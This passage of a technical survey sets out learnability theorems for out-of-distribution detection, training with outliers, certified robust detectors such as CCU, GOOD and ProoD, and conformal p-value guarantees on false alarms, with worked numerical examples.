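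Accepting the region is better if π is below 0.4, and flagging it is better if π is above 0.4. An algorithm can estimate the 20% from ID data, but not the 30% or π. It could accept only a fraction a of the region, in which case its excess risk would tend to 0.2(1 − a) as π approaches 0 and to 0.3a as π approaches 1. The best compromise, a = 0.4, still leaves a worst-case excess risk of 0.12, however many ID examples the algorithm has.

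Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable if in-distribution and OOD data overlap in at least one possible domain and the lowest values of R_in and R_out, the risks on in-distribution and OOD data, are both zero. When several known classes overlap one another, R_in can't reach zero, and they conjecture that detection is then learnable in some special cases even if the known classes also overlap with OOD data. With a single known class, any overlap with OOD data makes detection unlearnable for neural networks and for methods that threshold the energy or the maximum softmax probability.

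Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, treat π as known, which makes detection learnable for some sets of domains with overlap. They show that knowing π makes no difference when some rule has zero risk, because a rule with low risk at one value of π between 0 and 1 must have low R_in and low R_out, and so has low risk at every other value.

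### The impossibility theorems

If every domain is possible, detection is not learnable for any family H whose rules differ at all in which inputs they flag. This is Fang and colleagues' first impossibility theorem, and it follows from overlap.

Their second theorem covers the domains in which ID and OOD inputs never overlap. Detection is still not learnable if three conditions hold:

- For every input, at least one rule in H flags it.
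- H has a finite VC dimension, counting only whether a rule accepts or flags an input.
- There is no limit on how many different inputs a rule in H can accept.

Neural networks of a fixed size usually meet these conditions when inputs are continuous. A finite VC dimension makes learning possible in ordinary classification, but it is an obstacle here because the ID inputs could form almost any set, and a family with a finite VC dimension can't contain a suitable rule for each one.

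Measuring AUROC instead of risk removes the dependence on π but not the problem. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable for non-overlapping domains if the comparisons that the scores can make have a finite VC dimension d and there are at least (28d + 14) · log(14d + 7) possible inputs. For d = 10, about 1,470 inputs are enough. (The theorem also requires that, for any input, some score in the family ranks it below all others.)

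### When ID data are enough

If there are finitely many possible inputs and ID and OOD inputs don't overlap, a detector can memorise the ID inputs in its training data and flag all others. With m possible inputs and n training examples, the share of ID data missing from the training set averages at most about m/(e·n), where e is about 2.718. For 1,000 possible inputs and 10,000 examples, this bound is 3.7%.

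Fang and colleagues also prove that a neural network architecture can make detection learnable for all non-overlapping domains only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They assume that the loss for confusing two known classes is never greater than the loss for flagging an input from a known class as out-of-distribution. Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2024) prove the same for transformers, the architecture of most language models, in *How Out-of-Distribution Detection Learning Theory Enhances Transformer*.

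Digital images meet this condition, but the guarantee has little practical value because there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in CIFAR, and no training set could cover a useful part of them. Zhou and colleagues also give a lower bound on the probability that a transformer of limited size makes detection learnable. The bound is (1 − ε)^((K + 1)^(m + 1)), where ε is an approximation error, K is the number of classes and m is the number of possible inputs. With two classes and ten possible inputs, the exponent is 177,147, so even an error of 0.0001 reduces the bound to about two in a hundred million.

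A more useful positive result applies when developers know that only finitely many ID distributions are possible, though each may occur with any number of OOD distributions. Fang and colleagues prove that, if inputs are also bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. For each ID distribution and each ε > 0, H must contain one rule whose R_in and R_out are both within ε of their lowest values, whichever OOD distribution occurs. The excess risk can then fall almost as fast as 1/√n.

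Suppose the ID inputs lie between 0 and 1 on a line, and the OOD inputs lie either all between 2 and 3 or all between −2 and −1. If each rule in H has a single cut-off, "accept everything below 1.5" is perfect in the first case and "accept everything above −0.5" is perfect in the second. Each case meets the linear condition, but no rule in H works for both, so compatibility fails. If H also contains intervals, "accept everything between 0 and 1" works in both cases.

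With enough examples, the algorithm can identify which of the finitely many ID distributions produced them and use a rule suited to that distribution. The examples contain no evidence about OOD data, so the rule's success against every possible OOD distribution depends on what the developer assumed in advance.

Fang and colleagues also show that detection can be learned in some cases with infinitely many possible inputs. They assume that an equal mixture of ID and OOD data has a density between 1/b and b relative to a fixed reference measure, such as the uniform measure on a box. Every part of the box then contains a reasonable amount of ID or OOD data, so a sizeable part without ID examples must be OOD. Under this assumption, detection is learnable if some rule in H has zero risk in every domain and H is not too flexible.

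### Learnable without a known sample size

The definition above, which Garov and Chaudhuri call uniform learnability, requires the same ε(n) for every domain. A developer can therefore calculate in advance how many examples will bring the excess risk below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. In their weaker, non-uniform version, the algorithm draws examples until it meets a stopping condition. It must eventually stop and meet the same standard, but the number of examples it needs can depend on the domain, with no upper limit across domains.

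The basic learner accepts an input only if it is outside the OOD region in every domain that could have produced the training examples. It therefore never accepts an OOD input, so the only question is whether it eventually accepts nearly all ID inputs.

A learner can fail to learn detection even if ID and OOD inputs never overlap. Suppose the ID inputs are spread evenly over either the whole interval from 0 to 1 or the same interval with a tiny gap, which contains a single OOD point. If the gap is 0.00001 wide, there is a 99% chance that 1,000 examples from the whole interval all miss it, in which case the learner can't tell whether there is a gap. Since the gap could be anywhere between the examples, a cautious learner accepts only the points it has seen and flags almost all new ID inputs.

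Garov and Chaudhuri use this construction to prove that every algorithm, uniform or not, has an expected risk of at least π(1 − π) on some domain without overlap. At π = 0.5 this is 0.25. The construction supports a stronger conclusion. If an algorithm accepts a share v of the interval, its risk averaged over the possible positions of y is about πv + (1 − π)(1 − v), which is never lower than the smaller of π and 1 − π. A developer could achieve that smaller value by always accepting or always flagging.

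The example also disproves a conjecture from the 2022 version of Fang and colleagues' work, that detection is learnable if H is learnable in the ordinary sense and, for every domain, contains a rule that nearly minimises both risks. The class of rules that accept the whole interval except one point meets both conditions, because it has a VC dimension of 1 and contains a perfect rule for every domain in the example, yet detection is not learnable.

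### Distance and smoothness

Detection becomes learnable if ID and OOD inputs are always more than a known distance τ apart. Any input within τ of a training example is then safe to accept, so the cautious learner becomes a nearest-neighbour detector that flags everything else.

It is also uniformly learnable if the ID region has a diameter of at most R, and R is again known in advance. The proof divides the space around the ID data into at most M = (2√n · R/τ)ⁿ small cubes, where n is now the number of dimensions. About (M/ε) · log(M/δ) examples are enough to reach nearly all the cubes that matter. In two dimensions, with R = 1, τ = 0.1 and ε = δ = 5%, M is 800 and the bound is about 155,000 examples. In ten dimensions, M is about 10¹⁸. So the theorem shows that this kind of detector works in principle, but it gives no useful sample size for images.

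No minimum distance is necessary if one of the two densities is smooth. Garov and Chaudhuri assume that the density f satisfies |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C · ‖x − y‖^γ for known constants C and γ. If the OOD density is smooth and is zero on the ID region, it must be close to zero just outside it. With C = γ = 1, the OOD density is at most 0.01 within a distance of 0.01 from the ID region. Small areas around the training examples therefore contain few OOD inputs. If the ID density is smooth, it must fall towards zero as it approaches the OOD region, so the detector can accept the areas where it has seen enough examples.

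They also consider convex ID regions, which contain every point on the line between any two of their members. The detector can then accept everything inside the convex hull, the smallest convex shape around its examples. This can fail in two or more dimensions. If 99% of the ID inputs lie on the edge of a disc, the hull of any finite sample touches the edge only at the examples and misses almost all of that 99%. If the ID distribution has a density, it cannot put probability on the edge, and this failure disappears as the sample grows.

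| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Minimum distance τ | Yes | If the ID region has a known maximum diameter |
| Smooth ID or OOD density | Yes | If the ID region has a known maximum diameter |
| Convex ID region, two or more dimensions | No | No |
| Convex ID region and an ID density, two or more dimensions | Yes | No |

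Several of the negative results on uniform learning rest on a no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose there are arbitrarily large sets of inputs for which the possible domains include every split into ID and OOD inputs, combined with every probability distribution within each group. Then, for any number of examples N, every algorithm has an expected risk of at least the smaller of π and (1 − π)/2 on some domain.

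For N = 100, the proof uses 300 such inputs, of which 200 chosen at random are ID and the other 100 are OOD. After 100 examples, the algorithm has seen at most 100 of the ID inputs and cannot tell the rest from the OOD ones. Accepting all the unseen inputs has a risk of π, and flagging them all as OOD has a risk of at least (1 − π)/2. A minimum distance doesn't prevent this, because points spaced 2τ apart can still be split between ID and OOD in any combination.

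*GradPCA* (2025) contains a simpler theorem with the same name: for any ID distribution and any fixed detector, even the best one, there is an OOD distribution on which the detector is no better than guessing. For example, a detector that accepts 95% of ID inputs is no better than guessing if the OOD distribution has 95% of its probability in the accepted region. The theorem doesn't show whether such OOD data would ever occur.

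Garov and Chaudhuri conclude that detection may be less impossible in theory than earlier work suggested. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites both their paper and Fang and colleagues' as evidence that detection is learnable only under restrictive conditions. The two readings are compatible. Smooth densities are a mild assumption by the standards of statistics, but a developer can't confirm from ID data that OOD inputs are far from ID inputs, or even that the two don't overlap. Pearce and colleagues' results suggest that they sometimes overlap in feature space.

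All these results concern the worst possible domain. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that analysing average cases might explain why detectors do reasonably well in practice. The theorems also do not prevent a developer from certifying how one trained network behaves on particular inputs.

### Combining a detector with a classifier

Garov and Chaudhuri leave class labels out of their results, but they also prove that, without overlap, a developer can learn a detector and an ordinary classifier separately and then combine them. The classifier names the class of any input the detector accepts.

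When ID and OOD data overlap, combining the best detector with the best classifier can be worse than using a joint rule. In one example, two equally common classes and the OOD data all follow the same uniform distribution, and π, the probability that an input is OOD, is 0.4. Every input is then 60% likely to be ID, so the best detector accepts everything. The best classifier can only guess, and the total risk is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. A joint rule compares the 40% chance of OOD with the 30% chance of each class and flags everything, for a risk of 0.6. The score s2 from the comparison of joint objectives leads to the same decision.

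### What training outliers add

Fang and colleagues exclude outliers from training, as do Garov and Chaudhuri, so their impossibility theorems do not apply directly to a joint objective that includes outliers. Zhou and colleagues cite their own theory to support a loss term on outliers, but their definition of learnability also assumes that the algorithm trains only on in-distribution data. A theory of joint training has to explain when training on outliers from one distribution helps a classifier detect inputs from another.

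Kalan and Kpotufe (2023), in *Tight Rates in Supervised Outlier Transfer Learning*, show that very different outliers can lead to the same best rule for a detector that may flag at most a fixed share of ID inputs. Suppose ID inputs, training outliers and the OOD inputs in deployment are normally distributed with means 0, 2 and 4, all with standard deviation 1. Larger values are then stronger evidence of both kinds of outlier. If the detector may flag 5% of ID inputs, the best rule for both is to flag everything above 1.645. This rule misses 36% of the training outliers but only 0.9% of the OOD inputs in deployment. If the OOD inputs in deployment instead have mean −2, the same rule misses more than 99.9% of them.

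Training with outliers also leaves the detection rule undetermined in regions that contain neither training outliers nor ID inputs, just as ERM leaves the classifier undetermined where it has no training data. Kalan and Kpotufe address this by considering only rules that flag everything outside the ID region. Even when two sets of outliers lead to the same best rule, it can be learned faster from one than from the other, because only outliers near the rule's boundary help to locate it. This is a theoretical argument for generating outliers close to the ID data. *Transfer Neyman-Pearson Algorithm for Outlier Detection* (2025) replaces the error counts with smooth losses, as a step towards a usable algorithm.

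In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, Yao, Han and colleagues (2024) bound the error of a detector trained on outliers. One term in their bound does not shrink with more data of the same kind. Many rules may be ideal for the training outliers, and this term is the largest disagreement between any of them and the ideal rule for real OOD inputs. Adding new kinds of outlier can eliminate some of the rules that do poorly on real OOD inputs.

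Yao and colleagues conclude that more diverse outliers improve detection, but they prove only that greater diversity does not raise the upper bound, which could stay the same. Hendrycks and colleagues' detector hardly improved when they increased the number of outlier classes from 30 to 50.

A result in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) makes the value of broad coverage more precise. Learning from ID data alone resembles the older problem of learning a category from positive examples only. The paper cites Valiant's 1984 remark that it may be reasonable to speak of the distribution of elephants' attributes, but less so of non-elephants'. Natarajan showed in 1987 that, without further assumptions, positive examples are not enough to learn even a category bounded by a straight line in a plane.

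They prove that every family with a finite VC dimension becomes learnable if the developer also has unlabelled samples from a suitable reference distribution D. In the simplest case, D must satisfy

D*(A) ≤ D(A)/σ, for every set of inputs A

where D* is the distribution in deployment. No kind of input may be more than 1/σ times as common in deployment as in the reference data. (The constant σ has the same role as the weight ratio ρ in Aaronson and colleagues' theorem.) If half of the reference data come from D* and the rest from anywhere else, σ is 0.5. If only 1% do, σ is 0.01 and the required sample grows by a factor of about 2,500. ERM provably fails in this setting, so they use a constrained procedure that they call Pessimistic-ERM.

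For joint training, this suggests that outliers need not closely resemble the OOD inputs on average, as long as they include enough of every kind that will occur. However, the theorem assumes that a rule in the family separates ID from OOD inputs perfectly, and it requires D to cover both. Wild data meet this last requirement better than a cleaned set of outliers does.

### Learning from unlabelled test inputs

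*Beyond Perturbations* (2020) introduced PQ learning, in which the algorithm gets labelled examples from a distribution P and unlabelled inputs from the test distribution Q, with no assumption about how the two are related. It must make few errors on the inputs from Q that it accepts, and it must reject few inputs from P. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) explains that the limit on rejections applies to P because, if Q is completely different, the only safe choice may be to reject everything from Q. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), hardness results mean that a guarantee under arbitrary shift requires either structural assumptions or letting the algorithm decline to answer on some inputs.

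*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a recent bound for two classes that allows for noisy labels. The share of test inputs that the system accepts and misclassifies is at most

λ_test + R · (λ_train + err_train) + ε

Here λ_train and λ_test are the errors of a reference classifier on the training and test distributions, err_train is the training error of the learned classifier, and R is a parameter greater than 1. With both reference errors at 1%, a training error of 2%, R = 5 and ε = 1%, the bound is 17%.

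PQ learning fits covariate shift better than semantic shift, because it assumes that every test input has a correct label among the known classes. If we instead count every prediction on an OOD input as an error, every classifier is wrong on all OOD inputs. λ_test is then at least π, and the bound would hold even if the system accepted every OOD input.

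## Guarantees for a trained detector

The impossibility theorems rule out an algorithm that learns to detect every kind of OOD input from ID data alone. Narrower guarantees about a single trained network are still possible, and researchers have proved three kinds. The first is that the classifier's confidence is low far from the training data. The second is that its confidence stays low when someone slightly alters a given OOD input. The third is a limit on how often a detector flags ID inputs by mistake.

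### Low confidence far from the data

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, build two density models into the classifier. Their method is called Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), and its output for class k is

p(k | x) = [p(x | i) · p(k | x, i) + λ · p(x | o) / K] / [p(x | i) + λ · p(x | o)]

This is the same formula as the ideal solution for uniform targets. A network trained with uniform targets only approximates it, and the approximation may be poor away from the training data. CCU computes the formula explicitly, so it holds for every input.

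Each density is a Gaussian mixture, a sum of 100 bell-shaped bumps. CCU makes every bump in the outlier density at least twice as wide as the widest one in the ID density. Far from all the centres, the wide bumps therefore always win, and the output approaches 1/K for every class. More precisely,

p(k | x) ≤ (1/K) · [1 + ((K − 1)/λ) · p(x | i)/p(x | o)]

Suppose there are ten classes, λ is 1, and both densities are single Gaussians centred on 0, with standard deviations of 1 for ID data and 2 for outliers. The ratio of ID density to outlier density is then 2 · exp(−3x²/8). At x = 4 this ratio is 0.005, so no class can have a probability above 10.5%, whatever the network's logits are. This avoids the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved for ordinary ReLU networks.

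Meinke and Hein also give a formula for the distance beyond which confidence is guaranteed to be low, but it appears to lack a factor of √2. In the example, the formula puts confidence at no more than 11% from x = 2.6 onwards. Confidence can still be 22% at that point, and the 11% limit holds only from x = 3.7.

A similar bound covers a ball of inputs around a point. Meinke and Hein used it to find balls around images of random noise in which CCU's confidence is at most 1.1/K, then searched the same balls for images to which other methods give high confidence. With Outlier Exposure, the search always found an image with higher confidence than the median ID image, on all five datasets. With ACET, which they trained on worst-case alterations of photographs instead of noise, the search succeeded for at most 3.5% of the noise images.

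CCU classified 94.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 94.4% for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-100 the cost was larger, with 74.1% against 76.7%.

CCU is limited by its density models, which compare images pixel by pixel. These models can separate noise from photographs, but in pixel terms a photograph of a helicopter is not far from photographs of cars. Later work tested CCU's bounds around ordinary OOD images and found them too loose to guarantee anything.

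### Bounding every small change to an image

An attacker can often make a classifier confident about an OOD image by changing each pixel very slightly. Training against such changes, as ACET and ATOM do, does not rule out a stronger attack. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, attacked published ACET and ATOM networks, whose creators had reported near-perfect robustness. For ATOM's CIFAR-10 network, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the new attacks lowered the AUROC from 93.7% to 14.4% while changing pixels by less than the network was supposed to withstand.

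A certificate is a proof that no change of a given size can raise the confidence above some value. Interval bound propagation computes one by passing a range of values through the network instead of a single value:

1. Give each pixel a range from its value minus ε to its value plus ε.
2. For the upper end of a unit's range, combine positive weights with the upper ends of its inputs and negative weights with the lower ends. Do the opposite for the lower end.
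3. Apply the ReLU to both ends, and repeat for the next layer.

Suppose pixel x₁ ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and pixel x₂ ranges from 0.1 to 0.3. One hidden unit computes 2x₁ − x₂, which ranges from 0.5 to 1.1. Another computes x₁ + x₂, which ranges from 0.5 to 0.9. If the output is the first unit minus the second, the method gives it a range of −0.4 to 0.6.

The true range is only −0.2 to 0.4, because the output equals x₁ − 2x₂. The method gives a wider range because it does not account for both units depending on the same pixels. Its bounds always contain the true range, but the excess width can build up from layer to layer and may make the bounds useless in a deep network.

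Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, train a classifier to make these bounds small around its training outliers. They call the method GOOD, for guaranteed out-of-distribution detection. It bounds the difference between every pair of logits, which in turn limits the confidence. If there are ten classes and no logit can exceed another by more than 1, the top probability is at most

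1 / (1 + 9 · exp(−1)) = 23%

The loss for an outlier is log(a²/2 + 1), where a is the largest of these bounds on the differences. The logarithm keeps this loss from dominating the classification loss early in training, when the bounds are very large.

Requiring a certificate for every outlier worked badly on CIFAR-10. The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, which still included pictures of CIFAR-10 classes, so the network's confidence on in-distribution images also fell. A variant called GOOD₈₀ therefore requires certificates only for the 80% of outliers in each batch that are easiest to certify.

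To measure the result, the researchers replaced each OOD image's confidence with its certified upper limit and recomputed the AUROC. This guaranteed AUROC is a lower limit on what remains after any attack within ε. With ε = 0.01 and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, were:

| Training | Accuracy | Ordinary AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1 | 84.3 | 0 |
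| Outlier Exposure | 90.7 | 92.4 | 0 |
| GOOD₈₀ | 90.1 | 85.6 | 42.3 |
| GOOD₁₀₀ | 90.1 | 70.0 | 54.2 |

GOOD did far better on the easier problem of classifying house numbers, with an accuracy of 96.3% and a guaranteed AUROC of 98.1% against CIFAR-10 images, even with ε = 0.03. But GOOD needs a fairly shallow network to keep its bounds tight, which is why even the ordinary classifier in the table reaches only 90% accuracy. When Meinke and colleagues trained GOOD on CIFAR-100, its accuracy stayed below 25%.

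### ProoD: certifying only the detector

Meinke and colleagues avoid this restriction by certifying a separate binary detector and leaving the classifier free to be as deep as necessary. Their method, ProoD, uses the same formula as CCU but takes p(i | x) from the detector:

p(k | x) = p(i | x) · p(k | x, i) + (1 − p(i | x)) / K

If interval bounds show that p(i | x) is at most u throughout a neighbourhood, then no class probability there can exceed u + (1 − u)/K, even if the classifier is certain. With ten classes and u = 0.1, the limit is 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19.

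Training has three stages:

1. Train a small five-layer detector with a binary loss. For ID images the loss uses the detector's actual output, and for outliers it uses the upper bound over the neighbourhood.
2. Add a constant Δ to the detector's logit.
3. Freeze the detector and train the classifier on the combined output, with uniform targets for outliers.

The constant Δ corrects for the first stage, which treats ID images and outliers as equally common and so makes p(i | x) too low for ordinary use. It also weakens the certificate. Setting Δ = 3, the value used for CIFAR-10, multiplies the odds that an input is ID by 20. This raises a certified limit of 0.1 on p(i | x) to 0.69, and the limit on the class probabilities from 0.19 to 0.72. Meinke and colleagues choose Δ by hand because training would make it very large and lose the guarantee.

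ProoD also has low confidence far from the data. The detector's last layer has only negative weights, and its inputs are ReLU outputs, which are never negative. As x moves outwards along a ray, these outputs generally grow, which drives p(i | x) to 0 and every class probability to 1/K.

With OpenImages as the outliers for the CIFAR datasets and ε = 0.01, the results, in per cent, were:

| ID data | OOD data | Outlier Exposure, AUROC | ProoD, AUROC | ProoD, guaranteed AUROC |
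|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 91.1 | 89.8 | 46.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 97.3 | 98.3 | 53.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 77.4 | 76.6 | 17.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 92.3 | 91.5 | 19.7 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 96.9 | 96.9 | 57.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Aircraft | 99.7 | 99.8 | 67.4 |

Restricted ImageNet contains nine kinds of animal, and its outliers were other ImageNet pictures. ProoD's accuracy was 95.0%, 77.2% and 97.3% on the three ID datasets, within 0.2 percentage points of Outlier Exposure's. The certificate therefore barely reduces ordinary performance.

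It is less clear how useful the certificate is. A detector that gave every image a random score would have an AUROC of 50%, and no change to the image could lower it. Compared with that baseline, the guarantees for CIFAR-100 are poor. Actual attacks brought ProoD's AUROC to within 1.4 points of the guaranteed value, so loose interval bounds are not the cause.

At the usual threshold, ProoD's guaranteed FPR95 was 99.9% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and 100% for all the other pairs in the table, so the proof does not rule out an attack that gets practically every OOD image accepted. The small detector on its own had a guaranteed FPR95 of 87.5% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, but it also missed 83.9% of the unaltered OOD images. Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that none of the methods they compared gave useful bounds on this measure.

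A developer can add the certified detector to an existing classifier without retraining the classifier, but the guarantee is somewhat weaker than if the classifier is trained together with the fixed detector. Without retraining, the guaranteed AUROC fell from 46.1% to 44.7% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, and from 57.5% to 50.1% for the animals against flowers.

Each of these certificates applies only around a particular OOD image. If the detector already gives the original helicopter picture a p(i | x) of 0.9, the upper bound around it is at least 0.9, so the certificate is correct but gives no useful guarantee. Good results on test images also prove nothing about the next unknown object.

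*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) guarantees that a system refuses every adversarial example within a fixed distance, though the system also refuses some clean images. The paper contrasts this with an earlier framework, which guarantees that everything it flags is adversarial but can miss attacks. Both deal with small alterations, so neither would detect an unaltered picture of a new class.

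Many newer defences rely on test results instead of proofs. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, add random noise to many copies of an image and compute a detection score for each. They combine the median score with a measure of how much the scores vary, because scores for OOD images tend to vary more. Under attack, this raised AUROC by up to 40 points over earlier methods. They describe the resistance as empirical, and the history of ACET and ATOM is a reason to be cautious about relying on it.

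### Limiting false alarms

A limit on false alarms needs no assumption about the network at all. It needs only a set of ID examples that played no part in training. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, compare a new input's score s(x) with the scores of n such calibration examples:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≤ s(x)) / (n + 1)

If an input scores above only 9 of 999 calibration scores, its p-value is 10/1,000, or 0.01. A small p-value means that few ID inputs look as unfamiliar as this one.

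If the new input is also ID, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000 scores. It therefore has a 5% chance of being among the lowest 50, so a detector that flags every p-value of at most 0.05 wrongly flags at most 5% of ID inputs on average. This guarantee holds for any score, including the energy and the output of a binary head. It mainly requires exchangeability, which means that the order in which the calibration examples and the new ID input arrived carries no information.

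Nothing in the argument mentions OOD inputs. A random score satisfies the guarantee perfectly, and it misses 95% of OOD inputs.

The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets, and a developer normally has just one. The real false-alarm rate varies from set to set, following a Beta distribution. With 999 examples and a target of 5%, the standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points, so a rate of 6% would not be unusual. With 99 examples, the standard deviation is 2.2 points.

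Bates and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee for developers who find this one too loose. It raises the p-values so that there is, for example, at least a 90% chance of drawing a calibration set for which the limit holds at every threshold. With 1,000 calibration examples, a p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.038. The detector then flags fewer inputs, both in-distribution and out-of-distribution.

### Controlling the share of alarms that are false

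When OOD inputs are rare, most alarms can be false even if the detector flags only 5% of ID inputs. Bates and colleagues show that the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged inputs that are ID. For m inputs and a target share α, the procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

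Consider again 10,000 inputs of which 1% are OOD, with a target of 10% and 999 calibration examples. The smallest possible p-value is 0.001, and the procedure can flag inputs with this p-value only if there are at least 100 of them. About 10 ID inputs will have it by chance. The other 90 must come from the 100 OOD inputs, so the detector has to score about 90% of these below every calibration example. Otherwise the procedure will probably flag nothing, which also satisfies the guarantee. A larger calibration set allows smaller p-values, so fewer inputs need to have the smallest one before the procedure can flag them.

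*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) adds bounds on the share of false discoveries that hold for all thresholds at once, so a developer can look at the results before choosing a threshold.

Other ways of combining p-values can fail because the p-values all depend on the same calibration set. Fisher's test combines many p-values to decide whether a batch contains any outliers. If the batch is three times the size of a large calibration set, a test meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one 20.5% of the time. Bates and colleagues derive a correction.

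*Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) notes that its guarantee applies to each detector separately. If a system raises an alarm whenever any of three detectors does, and each wrongly flags 5% of ID inputs, the combined false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%. Repeated checks can also raise the overall chance of a false alarm. For robots, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore limits the chance of a false alarm at any point in a successful run, provided that conditions have not shifted since calibration.

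### An average can hide a group with many false alarms

In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, Lee, Park and Kang (2026) apply conformal p-values to the boxes that an object detector draws. They test the hypothesis that a box contains an object from a known class. Their score, PLUM, measures how far the features inside the box are from the average features of each known class.

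The score of an in-distribution (ID) object depends on the size of its box and on whether the edge of the image cuts it off. With all boxes ranked together on BDD100K's road scenes, the share of ID boxes flagged at the 5% level ranged from 0% in one group to 36.6% in another. PLUM compares each box only with calibration boxes of similar size and the same contact with the edge, which narrowed the range to between 2.6% and 5.8%.

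Comparing like with like also improved detection. With PASCAL VOC's everyday objects as the ID data, it raised the average AUROC from 74.2% to 93.0% using the same features. On the road scenes, with MS-COCO objects as the OOD data, PLUM accepted 24.4% of the unknown objects (its FPR95), compared with 60.0% for the energy score and 45.9% for VOS, even though PLUM involves no training.

Some of the measured separation may come from differences in the photographs rather than in the objects. When the researchers scored empty background boxes, PLUM separated PASCAL VOC images from OpenImages images with an AUROC of 73.5%. On the other pairs of datasets, the AUROC was within six points of chance.

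The formal limit on false alarms is also weaker in practice, because PLUM takes its calibration boxes from images that the object detector trained on, and these boxes may not be exchangeable with new ones. The narrow range on the road scenes was measured on validation images and does not follow from the theorem.

Joint training creates the same difficulty. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* uses calibration examples to decide how far from the ID data to place its artificial outliers. Because those examples influence training, the paper sets aside a second calibration set for the final p-values.

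### What a "safety guarantee" leaves out

None of these proofs establishes a limit on how often a self-driving car acts on an object it has misidentified, which is probably what a passenger would take "safety guarantee" to mean. A detector could satisfy every guarantee and still accept the helicopter as a car, because the picture is not far from the training images, the certified bound around it is high, and its p-value is 0.4.

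A detector can miss almost all OOD inputs while its guarantee on false alarms still holds. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested a detector with a certified limit on false alarms against an attacker who moved the features of OOD inputs towards those of ID inputs. The limit held throughout, and the average false-alarm rate fell slightly, from 5.8% to 4.5%, but the share of OOD inputs detected fell from 61.5% to 0.4%. Failure is unsurprising under the strongest attacks, which moved the features at least three-quarters of the way to an ID example, but moving them a quarter of the way already reduced detection to 21.6%.

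A developer who has a sample of real OOD inputs can limit misses by calibrating the detector on that sample instead of on ID inputs. If the detector accepts an input only when it scores above at least 950 of 999 OOD calibration examples, it will accept at most 5% of new OOD inputs on average. This limit holds only while new OOD inputs come from the same distribution as the sample, and a weak detector may have to reject most ID inputs to meet it. No useful limit can cover every possible OOD input, because some may look exactly like ID data.
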